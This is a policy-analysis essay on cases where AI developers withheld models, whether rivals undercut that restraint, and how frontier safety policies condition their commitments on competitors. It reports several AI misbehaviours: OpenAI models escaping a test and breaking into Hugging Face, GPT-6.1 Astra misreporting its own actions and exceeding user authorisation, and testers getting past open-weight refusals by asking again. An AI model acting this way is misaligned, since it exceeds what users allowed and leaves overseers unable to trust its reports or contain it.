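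### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent paragraphs on almost any subject, but declined to release the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full version on 5 November.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built a copy of GPT-2 and announced in June 2019 that he would release it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, and explained in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, that researchers would need habits of restraint by the time someone built something truly dangerous. His copy also turned out to be weaker than the original. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released a copy trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that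 others could easily do the same and that people working on defences needed a model to study.

Gokaslan and Cohen undercut OpenAI's restraint by releasing a full-size copy of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still watching for misuse of the smaller versions. OpenAI's refusal to release the full model may also have led them to copy it sooner, because the refusal had made GPT-2 famous and therefore worth copying. But OpenAI had found little evidence of misuse by November 2019, so the copy probably did little harm. OpenAI was mocked for having called the model dangerous but otherwise lost little.

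### Chatbots before ChatGPT

Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 but did not release it. Three months later, Facebook published a comparable chatbot, BlenderBot, that anyone could download. Google presented a stronger system, LaMDA, in May 2021 and also kept it in-house, except for a limited trial that began in August 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, 18 months after Google presented LaMDA. Google released its own public chatbot, Bard, in March 2023.

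The clearest sign of undercutting is that Google's restraint led two of its leading engineers to found a competitor, which released a product sooner than Google and with weaker precautions. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had worked on Google's chatbots and wanted to release them. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, before ChatGPT. Several families later sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had harmed their children and in some cases contributed to suicides. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought both men back.

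Google held back partly because its executives worried about chatbots that invent facts and insult people, and partly to protect its reputation and a search business that chatbots might damage. The wait proved expensive for its parent company, Alphabet, which lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023, after Bard made a mistake in an advertisement. By then Google had become less cautious. The New York Times had reported in January that the company planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing AI.

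Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research. To avoid setting off a race, it did not sell Claude until March 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, so within months a rival was offering the kind of product Anthropic had held back, and to far more people.

Anthropic's restraint may have failed because Anthropic did not make it public. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders rushed to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, OpenAI was reacting to Claude's existence without knowing that Anthropic meant to hold it back. A public promise to wait might have removed that reason to hurry, although OpenAI had other reasons and also had Google's chatbots to worry about.

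### A delay that came too late to matter

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight model for extra safety tests, because a developer cannot withdraw such a model after releasing it. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* noted that Moonshot introduced Kimi K2 the same week. OpenAI released its model, gpt-oss-120b, on 5 August. Epoch AI scores it at 140.8, below open-weight models that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released in May (142.2) and Alibaba released in July (145.8).

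The extra tests may have made OpenAI's model safer, but the delay couldn't keep the capability from anyone willing to use a Chinese model. The delay also didn't cause the Chinese releases, at least one of which came first.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but released it only to selected partners. The programmer Simon Willison explained that day that Anthropic thought the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft could use it to repair their own software. Anthropic did not plan to release this model to the public,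 but WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* quotes a statement that gives the eventual release of similar models as a goal.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found the two models on a par. GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, and it did slightly better on isolated expert tasks. Willison pointed out that, unlike Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 was already available to anyone.

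Epoch AI estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. But OpenAI had made much the same jump at about the same time, so Anthropic did not have a seven-month lead. A company that measures its lead against a trend can badly overestimate how long its restraint will remain effective.

OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.5 in 16 days, so Anthropic's restraint did not lead OpenAI to build it. But OpenAI released it with weaker limits on access. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had judged in April that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a general release. OpenAI evidently disagreed about its own model. Anthropic may have been too cautious, in which case the weaker limits did no harm, but they still meet the definition of undercutting.

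Anthropic itself released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, but *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic warned they were imperfect. A second version, Claude Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and was for selected partners. GPT-5.5 had been publicly available for almost seven of the nine weeks Anthropic spent preparing a public version.

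The software industry also needed protection from models with no working safeguards, and the gap between open and closed models matters more for that than the nine weeks do. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5's weights to itself, so it could still monitor users and block them. Safeguards on the open-weight models barely hindered AISI's testers, who asked again a few times when a model refused a task.

No open-weight model seems to have matched Mythos Preview by the autumn. The best at hacking in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which Epoch AI placed level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was already in use by 21 August, when *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed it. Epoch AI's estimate therefore implies that it matched the best closed models of February at the latest, before Mythos Preview.

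GLM-5.3 did not match it but was still dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Defenders have also been slow to use their extra time. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws listed 217 as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

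Holding back cost Anthropic little. It promised its partners $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, according to WaveSpeed. Together, these come to less than 1% of the more than $11.5 billion in revenue Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026.

### The forced withdrawal of June

Three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the episode as part of what amounts to a licensing system.

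This case shows what can happen when a leading company's best models suddenly become unavailable for 19 days, although it was not restraint in the usual sense because Anthropic did not choose to hold back. Customers could turn to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had been on sale since April. But OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, also faced limits. At the government's request, it initially restricted the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The government's orders did not bind Chinese developers, but they were several months behind and could not catch up in that time.

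### OpenAI's pause in August

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI was already having trouble with a model trained to work on its own for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company suspended staff access to that model while it wrote better tests.

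On 7 August OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the most serious level in its safety rules, in a forthcoming model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out what else it had stopped:

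- For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release.
- Its largest planned run of this training was still on hold.
- Much of the other work on Astra was waiting for more secure computers.

OpenAI continued its other research, training and products during the pause, according to its *Pacing our model development*. Sam Altman said that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

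OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" and published one figure that bears on the trade-off between safety and speed. Its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. The investigation of the break-in was cheap by comparison. Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated its computing costs at $4 million to $15 million (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)), and OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the quarter to June.

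Delay was a bigger worry because OpenAI was already behind. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that OpenAI's rivals had been releasing models faster. Anthropic put an improved version of Fable on general sale on 1 September, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. That was two weeks after OpenAI's statement, too soon for Anthropic to have trained a new model in response.

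OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown, and said it surpassed Anthropic's best models. If so, no rival had released a model that matched Astra during the delay. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the suspended training run would have produced, so outsiders cannot check whether a rival has since built the same thing.

The release suggests that OpenAI had moved closer to Anthropic's approach. In April it had sold a model as capable as Mythos Preview to everyone. In September it gave Astra to selected organisations first, so that they could repair their software. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this to Anthropic's handling of Mythos. OpenAI also kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Anthropic's example may have influenced the change, but so may the government's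 new interest in releases and the embarrassment over Hugging Face. The head start was also much shorter than in April. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying customers were to get the model within days.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it did so because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised.

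GPT-6.1 was also better than earlier models at finishing demanding tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from lazily giving up at obstacles. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models but worse at respecting its limits. Keeping a model within its limits is an example of a precaution that reduces performance, because a model that stops to ask permission gets less done by itself.

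OpenAI still had other new products after the cancellation. It had released two other GPT-6 models on 22 September. A line of always-on agents followed on 29 September, running on the existing GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so OpenAI went without a new top model for a few weeks longer than planned.

Google overtook OpenAI during those weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026). When GPT-6.2 Astra appeared, Artificial Analysis ranked it second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). Since no outsider has tested GPT-6.1, nobody can tell whether it would have beaten Gemini 4 Carbon, or whether Google's model replaced what OpenAI held back. Google must have been working on its model long before 28 September, so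 the cancellation is very unlikely to have prompted its development.

It is also doubtful that OpenAI's rival was less careful. On one of Artificial Analysis's tests, Gemini 4 Carbon guessed at 11% of the questions it could not answer correctly, while GPT-6.2 Astra guessed at 59%. This is only weak evidence, because the test measures honesty about facts, whereas GPT-6.1 had failed on honesty about its own actions. Still, it counts against the assumption that whoever gains from a company's restraint will be less careful.

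### The cryptography findings

The most recent case began in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, and told the US government. The National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research, according to a New York Times report that Digg summarises in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies announced no pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December. They restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

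This resembles the American secrecy about fission in 1940, when scientists withheld results from outsiders but continued the research. OpenAI and Anthropic are holding back together, which removes the most obvious rival for each, but others can do such work too. In November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, with expert guidance, had found two weaknesses in an old form of RSA, a widely used cryptographic system. These may be unrelated to what OpenAI and Anthropic found, but they show that a third company was searching the same field with some success.

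In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure and against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies. If the usual gap between leading developers holds, the companies have a few months before another developer can find the same weaknesses. Whether that is long enough depends on how fast everyone else can replace the affected systems.

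### Which cases count as undercutting

The table shows separately whether the capability arrived earlier because of the restraint and whether the rival took weaker precautions, since the two tests for undercutting have different results in several of these cases.

| What the developer held back | For how long | When a rival matched it | Sooner because of the restraint? | Weaker precautions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
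| Full GPT-2 (2019) | Almost 9 months | After 6 months | Possibly | Yes |
| Google's LaMDA (2021) | 22 months until Bard | After 16 to 18 months | Probably, through departing staff | Yes |
| First Claude (2022) | About a year | Within months | No sign that the restraint itself did this | Yes, in access |
| OpenAI's open-weight model (2025) | A few weeks | Before the delay | No | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 9 weeks until Fable 5 | After 16 days | No | Yes, in access |
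| Anthropic's top models, by government order (June 2026) | 19 days | GPT-5.5 was already close | No | Government limits on OpenAI too |
| Astra and OpenAI's training (August 2026) | 2 to 4 weeks, longer for the largest run | No known match before release | No sign of it | Nothing to compare |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Permanently, with a successor after about 7 weeks | Perhaps Gemini 4 Carbon, within weeks | No sign of it | No sign of it |
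| Cryptography findings (December 2026) | Still restricted | Not known | Too early | Too early |

In four of the nine cases, a rival released something comparable with weaker precautions. Only the case of Google's chatbots provides good evidence that the restraint itself sped up a rival. The people who built the product left Google and built it elsewhere. In most of the other cases, the rival had almost finished its own model before it could have known about the restraint.

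### What could be misleading about this record

Most of the recent pauses were too short to have a measurable effect. Two weeks of progress at the usual rate is about half a point on Epoch AI's index, and the margin of error on GPT-5.5's score spans more than 10 points. Even if a rival had gained the full two weeks on OpenAI in August, no published measurement could have shown it. The absence of undercutting in August is therefore weak evidence of what would happen during a six-month pause, which would give rivals time to change their plans, hire staff and win over customers.

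Companies also have commercial reasons to hold back and to say they are doing it for safety. OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 brought it a lot of publicity. Mythos Preview cost its partners two and a half times as much per token as Fable 5 later cost the public, so restricting it to large organisations may also have made business sense. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that some readers of OpenAI's August statement saw the pause as marketing, or as an excuse any laboratory could use for a disappointing training run. Outsiders can't easily distinguish such motives from real caution. The same article notes that OpenAI's investors were unhappy with its growth, which suggests the pause was not commercially motivated, since a company under that pressure has more to lose by pausing.

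If a company held back a model that was failing anyway, a rival that succeeded with a better one would seem to have taken its place, even though the restraint had no effect. This objection is weaker for GPT-6.1, because it was reportedly more capable than the model OpenAI was already selling.

Because some models are unreleased, published gaps can understate or overstate a developer's lead. The gaps are counted from the day a model becomes public, so a company that keeps a model to itself for two months has a real lead two months longer than the measured one. A rival may also have matched the model in private. OpenAI must have had something close to GPT-5.5 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but outsiders could not have known. Several developers might also be holding back the same capability at once, which a list of releases would not show.

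The biggest difficulty is the lack of a comparison case. Ideally, one would compare a capability that its developer withheld with a similar one released immediately, and see which spread faster. Hacking, where companies have held back most, doesn't provide even a rough version of this comparison, because open-weight developers were already slower to catch up in hacking before the restraint began. AISI measured a lag of six to 10 months for hacking in 2025, before any company had withheld a model because of its hacking ability, and by July 2026 the lag had shrunk. Restraint therefore can't explain why Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of the open-weight lag was longer for hacking (six to seven months) than overall (four months).

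## What developers promise, and on what conditions about rivals

Most leading AI developers have published safety policies that describe which capabilities they would consider dangerous and what precautions they would take before building or releasing them. Some of these policies also cover what the developer will do if a rival is less careful. These provisions show how companies reason about the argument for going first.

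### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. In it, Anthropic matched levels of capability to levels of protection, and said it would stop if it was about to reach a capability without the matching protection. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

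One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would treat a model as past this threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. A model past the threshold needed safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security that could keep criminals from stealing it. If Anthropic could not provide these, and no stopgap was as good, it would withdraw or delete the model. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was ready.

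Anthropic's pledge always included an exception for rivals, which grew over time. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a "clearly bad actor" whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it applied whenever another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because its contribution to the danger would be small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own systems, and to press the US government to act. In version 2.2 all of this is in a footnote, and many readers took the pledge to be unconditional.

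### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026 without the general pledge to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model is now a recommendation. Anthropic also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

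Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all acted but nobody wants to act alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong precautions, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful ones could no longer carry out safety research.

This contains all four premises of the argument for going first. Anthropic doesn't estimate how likely or how large any of these effects would be. It doesn't say how much it would reduce the danger from everyone else by going ahead, the quantity that mattered most in the arithmetic. A company that stops training new models can still study the ones it has, so it would lose only part of its ability to do safety research.

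Anthropic still concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the pledge because of a forecast. To use the old exception, it would have had to identify a developer that had passed a threshold or was about to. Now it can be the first to cross a threshold without the safeguards it recommends to the industry.

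Anthropic's (2026) announcement gives other reasons besides rivals. One is a "zone of ambiguity" in testing. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. More powerful models are available before longer studies finish. The company adds that governments have moved slowly, and that one company may be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for AI models "currently not possible". A developer with no rivals would still face the testing and security problems.

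### Three commitments that depend on competitors

An appendix to the new policy lists what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two of the commitments can require a delay, and both apply only to what Anthropic calls a highly capable model. Version 3.4 defines this as AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

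Anthropic promises to delay development and release if it has, or is about to have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Carlsmith calls this burning a lead. It may make little difference in practice, since leads among the top American companies are short. Clear evidence about competitors' unreleased models is also hard to get, as the arrival of GPT-5.5 so soon after Mythos Preview showed.

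Anthropic has also promised to match careful competitors. The promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Joint restraint could start this way without anyone to enforce it. But one careless competitor releases Anthropic from the commitment, so the commitment is less likely to apply when there are more competitors.

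The remaining commitment also covers less capable models. If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could match at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up. It does not promise to delay anything in the meantime, so the commitment helps mainly with precautions that don't slow a developer down.

The argument for going first is about a competitor that is both close behind and careless, and no commitment to delay covers that case. Anthropic may then go ahead even with a model it considers dangerous. If it justifies this partly by the danger other developers already pose, it must use its risk report to compare its models and precautions with theirs, explain the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside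 body that oversees the company, must approve the report.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026), for highly capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until it can argue that the risk is contained, or the lead is gone |
| All close competitors are careful | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Match their precautions, and delay if necessary |
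| A close competitor is careless | May lower its safeguards, but must admit the danger and press for regulation | No duty to delay, but must explain itself in a report |
| Anthropic can't tell | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Use its best judgment |

The last row may matter most, because Anthropic expects to often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Version 2.2 treated doubt about a model's abilities as a reason for caution, but both commitments to delay in version 3.4 need clear or strong evidence before they apply, so doubt about competitors is now a reason not to delay.

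After readers complained that the wording was unclear, Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. In version 3.4, it goes slightly further and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix doesn't cover, but neither statement obliges it to do anything.

### What other developers say about rivals

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge, OpenAI published a clause about rivals in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025)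 reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's reasoning in that it applies only after a rival has released something, whereas Anthropic changed its policy in anticipation. A rival's secret project, or a rumour about one, would not trigger OpenAI's clause.

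Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* (April 2026) likewise notes that certain precautions protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. In an earlier update, Google DeepMind (2025) had applied this point to security, calling it a "collective-action problem". The point is strong there because, if several companies have equivalent models, a thief can steal from the least secure company, and excellent security at the others achieves little. This observation doesn't release Google DeepMind from any precaution, though it could justify doing less.

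A company can get the effect of such a clause without mentioning competitors. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025 reserves its most serious category for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival has already released a comparable model, Meta's own model may no longer qualify. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, compares twelve policies, including Meta's framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

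### The case for dropping the pledge

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is the fullest defence of Anthropic's change. Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea for these policies in 2023 and led the rewrite at Anthropic. He works for the company and is married to its president, so he isn't neutral, but he is unusually frank about what went wrong.

He writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of the policies, which were meant to push companies to work harder on precautions, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He does not think careful developers should slow down on their own when others won't. That might change if a pause could persuade the rest of the world to act, but he expects that a pause based on ambiguous evidence would look like a false alarm.

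The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason to judge its own models leniently. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a very expensive pause, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that it hadn't. He believes that the company made no unreasonable decisions because of it. Anthropic's published record suggests that the decisions were getting harder. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before dropping the pledge, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this conclusion required more subjective judgment than it would have liked.

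A developer that punishes itself for finding danger will look for it less carefully. This is a better argument than the one about rivals, because it would apply even if every rival were careful. But a company could also deal with this problem by having outsiders judge the danger, without giving up the pledge.

Karnofsky denies that the current race is a prisoner's dilemma. He writes that some companies not far behind the leaders, which he declines to name, would see a unilateral pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would also take advantage of a rival's restraint, so this doesn't show that the race is a different kind of game. It would be different if a rival didn't want joint restraint either, like the developer in the earlier example that saw no danger. Such a rival would stop only if regulation forced it to. Karnofsky's claim depends on whether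 any leading company is like this, and he gives no evidence on that.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

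Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which they thought unlikely, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted the company to understate its own share of the danger. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit that it would not pause. They add that it could have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum spending on safety or a board vote before it releases very capable models, neither of which would weaken its position in a race much.

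### The case against

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees that Anthropic was right to be honest but thinks it broke a promise. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) collects evidence that people inside and outside the company understood the pledge as binding. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to its commitments. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for this impression, but notes that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy.

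Mowshowitz's main concern is the effect on cooperation. He argues that if Anthropic's restraint was always going to depend on other developers, Anthropic should have said so prominently from the start, because that would have given them more reason to join in. He expects that pointing to a worse competitor will now serve as an excuse for going ahead with almost anything. He has promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time to its real disadvantage.

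His complaint fits the models, in which a promise can reassure a rival if breaking it would seriously harm the developer that made it. Breaking its pledge did Anthropic fairly little harm. The company drew critical headlines and lost some people's trust, but its revenue still ran to billions of dollars a quarter. It also gave up the pledge before keeping it required much sacrifice, so a rival that had slowed down because it trusted the pledge would have made a mistake. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and that he saw no way to have the necessary security ready by then without something like a pause.

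The criticism grew on 18 November, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision. The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

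Some of the signers want to slow AI development and others want to speed it up, so they can't all be objecting to the same thing. Their agreement shows that a wide range of people see a gap between what Anthropic warns about and what it does. It is little evidence of whether a pause by Anthropic would have made anyone safer, which is the point Karnofsky and Kaplan dispute.

### Whether the clauses help to cause the race

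If every developer may relax its precautions because of the others, the clauses could produce the race that they describe. That depends on where the developers start. Two companies that match each other's precautions have no reason to change if both start with strong ones, but if both start with weak ones and each waits for proof that the other has improved, they may wait forever. In the game by Han and colleagues, the developers that copied their rivals could hold out against careless ones because they started safe.

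Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them. It now begins with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The objection therefore has some force for the strongest safeguards, but much less for those Anthropic has promised to keep in any case.

OpenAI's clause, by contrast, lets it lower its precautions when a less careful rival releases a dangerous system, provided that it stays above the rival's level and judges that the change adds little to the overall risk. On a scale from 0 to 10, if OpenAI is at 10 and the rival is at 4, OpenAI may go down to 5. A third company with the same clause can do likewise, which leaves both companies just above the least careful developer. The clause can therefore spread a decline in standards that another developer starts, but two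 companies with this clause never have a reason to lower their precautions if no careless rival exists.

The reasoning about small contributions is harder to defend. Suppose each developer that goes ahead has a separate 15% chance of causing a disaster.

| Developers that go ahead | Chance of at least one disaster | Added by each developer, given the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15 points |
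| 4 | 48% | 9 points |
| 10 | 80% | 3.5 points |

As more developers go ahead, the total danger rises and each one's contribution shrinks, so a rule that lets a company proceed when its own contribution is small becomes easier to satisfy as the situation gets worse. If the failures overlap completely, each contribution is zero as soon as there are two developers, as with Parfit's two shooters. Anthropic's reporting rules partly address this by also requiring the company to disclose when it thinks the total danger is high, though disclosure informs the public without reducing the danger.

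The clauses can't have started the race, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were competing over chatbots before any of these policies existed. There is little sign so far that Anthropic's retreat made its main competitor less careful. OpenAI paused some of its training six months later and cancelled a release the month after that, which shows that a company can hold back on its own even after a leading rival has declared that such restraint makes little sense. OpenAI had its own reasons, above all the break-in at Hugging Face, so the change in Anthropic's policy may still have been harmful.

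### Promises compared with conduct

Anthropic's policies have twice been a poor guide to whether it would show restraint. The company is not known to have paused because of the pledge in the two and a half years that it lasted. Six weeks after dropping the pledge, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability, a danger that version 2.2 had listed only as something to keep assessing and that version 3.0 had left out.

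Karnofsky predicted in February that no leading company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like these. OpenAI's slowdown in August comes closest to a counterexample, because it followed a warning under the company's own safety rules. Whether it was long enough to count as significant is debatable.

The policies do seem to have changed what companies do when the burden is moderate. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with filters that make it much harder to get help with chemical and biological weapons from its models. Building them required many departments to cooperate, and he thinks a publicly declared goal made this possible. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its own, and that some companies have since added filters against biological weapons. This is Anthropic's account of its own influence, but it fits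 the order of events. Here rivals followed a careful developer, at least where the burden was manageable.

Promises are much weaker evidence of what a company would do if holding back might make it lose its place among the leaders. No company has yet faced that choice with a binding policy in force. A pledge to pause brings praise whether or not the company means it, while an admission that it would probably keep going brings criticism, so a company has less reason to make the admission if it isn't true. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is therefore probably a better guide to the company's intentions than version 2.2 was.

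### From conditional promises to joint restraint

If a company that slows down alone would lose too much to its rivals, the obvious remedy is for companies to slow down together. Anthropic writes in its policy that its recommendations would work best if outside bodies applied them to all the leading developers. Williams and Freund reply that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should be campaigning harder for regulation.

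The discussion moved in this direction during the summer of 2026. In July, industry staff backed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "Pacing" here means what it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Amodei's essay also raises the problem of antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. A promise among AI companies to delay their products could look like a cartel, and good intentions might not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its defence that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. However, companies can lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, and a government can grant exemptions. A policy like Anthropic's, in which each company decides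 for itself how to respond to the others, probably carries less legal risk than a pact but is much easier to abandon.

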